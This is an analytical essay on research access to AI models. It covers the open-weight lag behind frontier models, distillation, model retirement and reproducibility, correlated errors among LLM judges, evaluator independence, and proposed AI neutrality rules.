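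Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have narrowed the gap since then. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched on Moonshot's API, two points above Fable 5.1 and three below Opus 5.5. He says no open-weight model had previously done so well against frontier models. By the earlier estimate, a group loses about a fifth of its research labour if it is three months behind and 37% if it is six months behind.

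The lag also varies widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on the same company's index, shows a gap of nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and of 2 to 3.5 months for more recent releases. By Raschka's calculation, DeepSeek's next major model, R1, was 130 days behind when it came out the following month. Either model alone would have been a poor basis for extrapolation.

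### Why the real gap may be larger

General indexes average over many skills, and open models lag further in some of them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises, where a model must work through a simulated network, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Research is more like the longer exercises, so a lag measured on short questions may understate how far open models are behind in research.

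| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Average for the best open model, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

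The lag in cybersecurity may be shrinking, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still rated GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Open models also lagged outside cybersecurity. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

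Benchmarks can also overstate how good open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because open-model developers work harder to raise their public scores. Even without cheating, if a team keeps whichever training changes raise a model's score on a well-known coding test, the score will rise faster than the model's coding ability.

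A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through third-party hosts, and a host with a faulty setup can lower a model's score.

These estimates all leave out models that nobody outside the laboratories can use. Ergo was six months behind in December when measured from the release of Fable 5, but eight months behind when measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview. A researcher who relies on open models is behind laboratory staff by the open-weight lag plus the release lag. If each lag is three months, the researcher has about 37% less research labour than an equally skilled employee with the same number of agents.

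That handicaps researchers but hardly excludes them, so on these figures the third premise is too strong as a claim about most AI research today. It holds best for work that depends on abilities only the newest models have. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Open models then make those tasks much cheaper, usually after people with access to the closed models have had the first chance at the results.

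### Research done with open models

Some research is only possible with open weights, or is much easier with them. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues tested how little training a model needs to reason at length. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which many student projects could pay for. When the model was about to stop reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to its text so that it would continue. On competition mathematics, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27%. Open weights let them retrain the model and intervene in its reasoning as it ran.

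Open models can also do hard technical work as agents. Ament and colleagues (October 2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A small security group could do the same study without applying to a trusted access programme.

Cases like the second are harder to find in AI research itself, because papers rarely record which coding agent wrote the scripts. A notable result may have depended heavily on Kimi or GLM without anyone outside the group knowing.

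The largest open models are too big for most academics to run on the GPUs available to them. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which presumably means about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes. Four of the larger A100s, as many GPUs as a typical academic can use, hold 320 gigabytes in total, about a fifth of that. Most academics would therefore have to pay a hosting company. They could choose among hosts, though, and neither Moonshot nor any single host could cut them off from the model altogether.

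Groups with modest hardware can run smaller models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. A year is a long time in this field, but these models are still good enough for a lot of routine scripting.

Open weights also let users avoid Anthropic's block on using its models for AI development. If someone runs Kimi on their own machines, Moonshot can't reroute their requests. A start-up that wants help with distributed training can get it from Kimi, which matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index.

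### Who gains most from AI assistance

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) is the best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most. A software company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Teams got it at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. Across 5,179 workers, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled barely changed. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The tool seems to have passed on the habits of the best staff, who therefore gained little from using it.

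Suppose a novice solves 50 problems in the time an expert solves 100. If the novice improves by 34% and the expert stays at 100, the novice solves 67, and the expert is 1.5 times as productive instead of twice. But everyone in the study used the same assistant, so the results don't cover the case the access argument is about, in which the expert has a better one.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a text detector to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, then compared those authors' output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using one. Adopters posted about a third more papers on the server for physics and computer science, and over 50% more on the servers for biology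 and social science. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

The obvious explanation is that the first group used to spend more time writing in English. If so, language models removed a barrier unrelated to the quality of researchers' ideas, which is how optimists expect the gains to spread. But names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and researchers may start using AI just when they have several papers to write. Some of the extra papers were also probably weak work that read well. Among papers written with AI, those with more elaborate prose were less likely to get published, the reverse of the usual pattern.

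The evidence on programmers, whose work is closer to AI research, conflicts on whether AI helps less experienced people more. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) reports three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given a tool that completes code as they type finished about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) analyses over 30 million changes to public code by about 160,000 developers. It finds that AI raised output by about 3.6% and that only experienced developers benefited significantly.

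The trials are better evidence about cause and effect, but they tested an old tool in companies where someone else often decides what a junior developer works on. On public projects, people choose their own tasks, and experience helps them choose.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) suggests the same thing. In a five-month trial, 640 Kenyan business owners got either an AI adviser based on GPT-4 or a standard business guide. The average effect was nil. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse with the AI than without it. They had asked for help with harder problems, and the advice was only useful to someone who could tell which parts to follow. (A much-cited paper on a materials laboratory, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*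 (2024), also found that the best scientists gained most. MIT disowned it in 2025 because it had no confidence in the data, so it should not count for either side.)

AI research contains both kinds of work. Getting a training script to run is like customer support, since somebody has solved the problem before and the model can supply the solution. Deciding which experiment is worth running is more like running a business. Models still seem to be poor at that, since they performed near chance when choosing between safety proposals. AI therefore probably helps researchers most when they have good judgment but lack engineering skill, colleagues or fluent English. Many such researchers surely work outside the large companies. AI is less useful to people who can't yet tell which research questions are good.

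### How much open models owe to distillation

If open developers catch up by copying closed models, they are less independent of the leading companies than they look. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains another model (the student) to produce the same text. The student's developer gets, for the price of the API calls, worked examples of a good way of reasoning that the teacher's developer may have spent a great deal of money finding through trial and error.

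The s1 project achieved a striking result by training an open model on only 1,000 worked answers. Those answers came from Google's Gemini, so the project still depended on access to a closed model.

Anthropic says companies are distilling models on a much larger scale. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. These companies are Anthropic's competitors, and its account does not establish how much the exchanges improved their models. Distillation can't fully explain their progress, since MiniMax uses more compute on experiments than on its final training runs, which a company that only copied would have little reason to do. Epoch AI had earlier judged that distillation could make the gap with the leaders several times smaller.

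If that is right, effective blocking could make the gap several times larger again. Providers could limit suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or, most effectively, keep their best model for their own staff, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. A long release lag would then keep the closed model from researchers and also delay the open model that would have been distilled from it.

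However, developers can use open models to train other open models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to train smaller open models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Once one open developer reaches a new level of capability, by whatever means, others can follow by training on its model's outputs, without needing permission from a closed provider.

Closed companies may also gain an advantage that is harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback. Someone who downloads an open model usually sends nothing back to its developer, so Moonshot learns much less from each user than Anthropic does. According to the same article, open models are likely to do well in repetitive automated tasks, where price matters more than having the best model. In most frontier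 research, the quality of the model matters more than its price.

### Dependence on a few, mostly Chinese developers

The supply of strong open models is also less secure than their number suggests. Of the 324 models tracked in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, only 23 advanced the open frontier when they came out. Recent advances have come mainly from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. By Raschka's figures, an American university that had to give up Chinese models in December would have gone from three months behind the frontier to six. The lag would presumably have been longer before Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

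These companies have commercial reasons to stop giving their best models away. Open-weight models earn little for how much they are used, and, according to Interconnects, their future will probably depend more on economics than on technical ability. Moonshot already sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights. If it extended that period to six months, most users would notice little change because they use a hosted version anyway, but one company would again decide who could use the model. Competition between the four developers makes this less likely, because a company that delayed releasing its weights could lose users to one that didn't.

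Governments could also intervene. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk applies to certain closed models but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For now, this favours open models, since a review can delay a closed release while an open developer can post its weights without waiting for one.

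People who want to end that exemption argue that an open release can't be undone and that users can strip out its safeguards. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, answers that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and he thinks a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

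The Firefox study partly supports the critics. An attacker could have built the same exploits before ordinary users got the update, each for about the price of a laptop. But if open models reach a dangerous level of skill six or seven months after closed ones, defenders with early access to the closed model have that long to find and fix the flaws first. A rule that delayed only the most dangerous open releases might preserve most of this benefit with little harm to AI researchers, although it would have the same problem as Glasswing: a model good at finding flaws is also a good programmer.

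This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because open models become better substitutes as they approach the frontier, but the case for restricting them also grows stronger. A ban would not remove the copies that people already have, but those copies would fall further behind as closed models improved. Even a ban on hosting Chinese models alone would cut most American academics off from K3.1 Pro, because few of them have the hardware to run it themselves.

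## What dependence on a few providers does to research

Depending on a few companies can harm research even when a group has all the model access it wants. A provider may retire the model used in a published study, so that nobody can repeat the study. Groups that use similar models may all make the same mistake. Researchers may also come to favor questions that suit the tools, hold back criticism of a company they need, or leave to work for it. The evidence is fairly good for retired models and shared mistakes, but much weaker for the other effects.

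### When a provider retires a model

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, a model for writing code. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that Codex had been in a free beta for more than a year and that people were using it for many other purposes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, as they reported in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks. After researchers complained, OpenAI let them apply for continued access for a limited time, but did not make clear who would qualify.

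Suppose one of those papers reported that a new way of writing prompts raised Codex's score on a set of problems from 50% to 60%. Another group tries it on GPT-3.5 and finds no improvement. The method may only work on Codex, or the original result may have been a fluke, and nobody can tell which without access to Codex.

A closed model creates this problem when it is part of the experiment, as a judge, a source of labels or the object of study. Nearly half of recent language-processing papers use a closed model this way. The problem doesn't arise when a coding agent only writes the scripts for an experiment, because the scripts still run after the provider retires the agent.

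Companies now give much more notice than OpenAI gave in 2023:

| Model | Notice given | Access ends | Length of notice | Provider's stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex (beta) | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days | None stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 60 days |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
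| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |

The current retirement dates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own lists. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half that and did not explain why on the list. It can retire preview models with two weeks' notice. The 60 days' notice in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is short for academic publishing. A group that submitted a paper based on Sonnet 4.5 in late September and received reviews in December could no longer run the extra experiment the reviewers requested.

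A paper can quickly lose the models it studied. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), published in May 2026, compared nine models as judges of short texts. Anthropic has since retired one of them, Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in January, so a third of the panel will be gone within about eight months of publication. With effort, researchers could probably keep using some of these models a little longer, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Most of the other judges have open weights, so anyone with the hardware can keep running them.

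Providers can also remove settings. Kohli ran every judge at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and researchers often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable, though not identical. Anthropic's newer models reject any change to the setting, and its latest API version, from October 2026, removes it. A researcher who wants a stable measurement from one of these models now has to ask each question several times and average the answers, which costs more.

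### Keeping old models

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers in the middle of a study. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore make a retired model available again, but until it does, outside researchers can't query it.

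One retired model, Claude Opus 3, is still available. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and researchers can request it through the API, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic intends to grant those requests liberally but has not promised similar access to other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of its character, though a model that many papers used as a judge might have been more valuable to science.

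Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a LessWrong post, asked how OpenAI could then offer around a hundred. OpenAI's plan to shut down at least a dozen text models between December 2026 and April 2027 partly answers that question. There may also be an option between keeping a model fully available and retiring it. Most researchers who want to repeat an experiment could wait a few weeks, so a provider might load each old model for one day a month and run the accumulated requests. Commenters on the same post disagreed about whether occasional restarts would be much cheaper than keeping a model running.

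The simplest protection is to use an open-weight model. The European Open Source AI Index concludes from the Codex episode that reproducible research strictly requires open models. That seems right for experiments where any competent model would do, but requiring open models would rule out most research on how GPT or Claude behaves, which hundreds of millions of people use. For such studies, publishing every prompt and answer is a reasonable second best. Other researchers can then check the analysis, though they can't run new prompts on the model.

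AI also makes some kinds of checking much easier. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that anyone can now ask Claude Code to write a notebook that repeats a paper's analysis, and then vary the authors' choices. Few human reviewers had the patience for that. For a paper whose data are public, this benefit may well outweigh the harm from retired models, but it doesn't help when the data came from a model that is no longer available.

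### When many studies share a mistake

Scientists trust a finding more when several groups reach it independently. Suppose five groups test different methods for training a chatbot, and all five use the same model to judge which answers are better. If that model favors long answers, every method that makes answers longer will look like an improvement. Combining the five papers in a review can make the result look more certain than it is, because averaging reduces random errors but not an error that all the studies share.

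Using a different model for each study would fix this if the models made different mistakes. Kohli tested that assumption with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

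$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 here, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 they would have been worth five. At 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% if equally accurate judges had voted independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators also made correlated errors, but their votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the study's three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

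Sentence pairs like these are often ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But the models did no better at picking the stronger of two chatbot answers, where the panel was worth two independent votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

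That last finding is worrying, but some of it could come from flaws in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on an error, and this will happen most often with the best models. A misleadingly worded question has a similar effect. Neither flaw is likely to explain all the agreement, because Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

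Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all available models fail on the same problem. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), every one of the 67 models, from 21 developers, was wrong. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, so someone who knew only how often pairs fail together would have underestimated how often all the models do. With only 17 such problems, the 5.2% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

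More competition among providers would probably reduce shared errors, but not by much. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing open models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Most of the shared error seems to come from what nearly all developers have in common, perhaps their training data and methods, so a field that relied on 20 companies' models instead of three would still have most of this problem.

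A second model is still useful. Chen found that a varied group of models beat a more uniform one of the same quality, because the gains come from models that fail on different questions. But a small hand-labelled sample is a better check than a third or fourth model. In the example of the five chatbot studies, a few hundred human comparisons could have revealed the judge's bias toward long answers, but another company's model might well have shared it.

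### Which questions researchers choose

A tool that makes some research much easier also gives people a reason to do more of it. The largest study of this is by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology had applied AI.

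One study found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, but AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. The study represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely a sample of points spread. AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than the same number of other papers, and the range was narrower in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

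Hao and colleagues' best explanation is that AI works well where data is plentiful, so research that uses AI gathers in those areas. They found almost no relation between AI use and how popular or well funded a topic already was.

This is weaker evidence about today's AI researchers than it first appears. Most of the data predate chatbots, and "AI" in this study mostly means methods such as image-recognition networks that a scientist trains on measurements. The results for the years since 2023 show the same pattern, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. They deliberately excluded computer science. They also identified AI use from titles and abstracts, so a biologist who had Claude write all the analysis code would normally count as a non-user.

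The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, and only 0.75% of the papers in the study used AI, so even a much narrower focus among them could hardly have narrowed science as a whole. Papers that share a method may also look alike partly because they share its vocabulary. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference in productivity, although the gap remained among scientists who had started their careers in similar positions.

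*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) appears to report the opposite. Research that adopted AI scored higher on citations and on two measures of novelty, though this depended heavily on how the researchers used it. Both findings can be true. If a hundred groups apply the same new technique in the same year, each paper will look novel compared with earlier work even though the hundred papers closely resemble one another.

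In AI research itself, the evidence that available models influence which problems people study is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic has published an essay by the physicist Matthew Schwartz on looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, meaning those that suit what current language models can do. Choosing problems this way can be reasonable, since research that has become ten times cheaper is often worth doing first. The risk is that many researchers use the same models and so favor the same kinds of problems. If today's models are much better at experiments with a clear score than at open-ended questions, AI researchers may run many benchmark experiments and neglect problems that nobody knows how to score.

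Providers can also directly influence which topics researchers choose by blocking certain requests. A student whose requests about pretraining keep going to a weaker model may decide to study something else. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and it would be hard to see in publication records, which don't include abandoned projects.

### Whether researchers can criticise their suppliers

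An evaluator that needs early access to a company's models has a reason not to annoy the company. A university group with free credits has the same reason, though a weaker one. This can matter even if the company never threatens anyone, because people can tell that access is a favour.

AI companies decide who gets special access, sometimes on unpublished criteria, as with OpenAI's form for Codex researchers. They can control some of what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's autumn assessment. They have also cut off customers for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did to Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025.

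Those cut-offs were aimed at competitors, and none was retaliation for an unfavourable finding. METR's experience is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. In May 2026 METR publicly objected to the staff survey behind Anthropic's risk assessment, and in August Anthropic gave METR's staff access for eleven weeks. METR then reached a less favourable conclusion about the company's summer models than Anthropic had.

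Criticism has even improved access. After researchers objected, OpenAI offered them more time with Codex. In June 2026, Anthropic reversed its hidden limit on Fable 5 after widespread outrage from researchers, as Willison records. But joining a public outcry is much safer than being the only organisation with confidential access and bad news to report. METR is also unusually well known, so a company that shut it out would attract attention. A three-person group that relies on one provider's goodwill might reasonably be more cautious.

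That such groups hold back is conjecture. Self-censorship leaves little trace, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it is rare. Researchers could look for it by comparing what the same evaluator writes about similar findings at companies that do and don't give it special access. An evaluator could also publish its methods, and the results that would worry it, before it sees the model, so that readers could tell if the final report was more lenient than the plan.

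It would help if evaluators routinely disclosed the terms of their access. Readers could judge the findings better if they knew which version of a model the evaluator tested, what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and who could edit the report. If only dissatisfied evaluators disclose these terms, disclosure will look like a complaint, and evaluators who want to keep their access will avoid it.

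### Careers

The companies that sell the strongest models also compete with universities for AI researchers. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026, written with Bharat Chandar) describes friends and colleagues leaving posts at prestigious universities, including Stanford and the University of Texas. One attraction is the companies' tools. The essay cites an OpenAI estimate that AI agents, using models months ahead of the public ones, do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by the company's median researcher. This estimate measures the agents' output, not how much faster the research goes. Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the independent expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

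Access to better models may well make jobs at industry laboratories more attractive, but it can't have started the move to industry. Most new AI PhDs were already going there in 2020, before there were useful coding agents, and pay and computing power were reason enough to go. One could find out how much model access adds by asking people who have just moved whether they would have stayed if their university had offered the same tools at the same salary. Many would probably have left anyway.

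In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists on average, 1.99 instead of 2.89. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead a project, and reached that stage in an expected 7.3 years instead of 8.7. If coding agents have the same effects, there would be fewer places for beginners, but those who get one would have better prospects. University AI laboratories might then train fewer students and lose more of them to companies. However, the data come from other sciences and mostly from an earlier kind of AI.

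### The cost of changing provider

Switching coding agents is fairly easy, but a group that replaces the model it has used as a judge has to grade its answers again. A second model such as Opus 5.5 could grade 10,000 answers of about 2,000 tokens each for roughly $100. Establishing that the new judge is good takes more work, since checking 500 of its verdicts by hand, at two minutes each, takes about 17 hours. If the new judge is stricter than the old one, the group may also have to rewrite its results.

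Fine-tuned models are the hardest to move, because a customer who fine-tunes a closed model never receives the weights. OpenAI switches off fine-tuned versions together with the model they were built on. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. A group with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January and be unable to train a successor the same way. It will still have its training data, and could start again with an open-weight model, whose weights it can keep.

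Smaller changes also add up. Over the same months, OpenAI has been shutting down its tools for building agents and running evaluations, and Anthropic's removal of the temperature setting will break any old script that uses it when the script is moved to the new version of the API. Adapting to such changes takes time whether a researcher stays with a company or leaves, so the changes don't tie researchers to one company. A coding agent can now do much of the tedious work.

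Business customers as a group do move between providers. Menlo's estimate of OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025. Dependence on one provider is mainly a concern for researchers who have fine-tuned closed models, or whose long-running measurements would no longer be comparable if the model changed partway through.

### Neutrality rules

Some forms of dependence would matter less if providers had to treat their customers alike. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a law requiring this, modelled on the net neutrality rules for broadband companies. A provider that sells access through an API could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between customers in similar situations, counting its own products as customers. It could still offer everyone tiers at different prices, and it could refuse unlawful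 uses, AI efforts by adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

Ramzanali and Rajan trace the idea through telephone networks, railways and banks back to English inns, which had a similar duty in the fourteenth century. They think a model provider has a lot of power over a start-up whose whole product runs on its model, much as an innkeeper on a lonely road had over a traveller at nightfall.

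Their main example is Windsurf, which would have kept its access to Claude under such a rule. They also describe how Anthropic acted in January 2026 to limit the use of Claude by xAI, a rival developer that used the model through Anthropic's customer, the coding tool Cursor. They prefer an act of Congress because a Federal Trade Commission regulation would end up in court, antitrust suits would have to proceed one company at a time, and companies have little reason to bind themselves voluntarily.

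One objection is that competition already protects customers, because they can leave a provider that treats them badly. Rapid changes in market share suggest that many do. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even if the leading provider keeps changing, a few months of dominance after each major release may be enough to ruin a start-up. Windsurf's experience partly supports their argument. When it lost direct access to Claude, it could still offer other companies' models, but some of its users left for competitors. An academic who lost access in the same way would more likely have been delayed by a few days.

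Security is a harder problem for the proposal. Anthropic's block on frontier AI development seems to be the kind of discrimination that the rule targets, because the company lets its own staff use its models for work that it forbids to customers. Anthropic could answer that the block reduces a security risk and so falls under the exception. If regulators accept that argument easily, a provider can protect its lead by calling its rivals dangerous, but if they almost never accept it, providers may have to sell help that they have good reason to withhold. A regulator would need to know whether the company applies the same standard to developers whose safety practices are as strict as its own, which evidence can show.

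The rule could also backfire on researchers, because it would apply only to models that a company sells. A company that had to serve its competitors on equal terms would have one more reason to keep its best model for its own staff. Commercial pressure discourages this, but mostly for models that rivals can already match. Adding a limit on private head starts, like the one Patel proposed, would close this loophole but would make the law much more intrusive.

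Even a well-designed neutrality rule would mainly help companies. A start-up with investors can hire lawyers to prove that a provider discriminated against it, but a doctoral student whose request went to a weaker model can't, and may not know that it happened. Equal prices don't help a department with no budget. A provider that retires a model for everyone at once treats all its customers alike, so the rule would not have helped the researchers who lost Codex, who needed longer notice and a way to run the old model.
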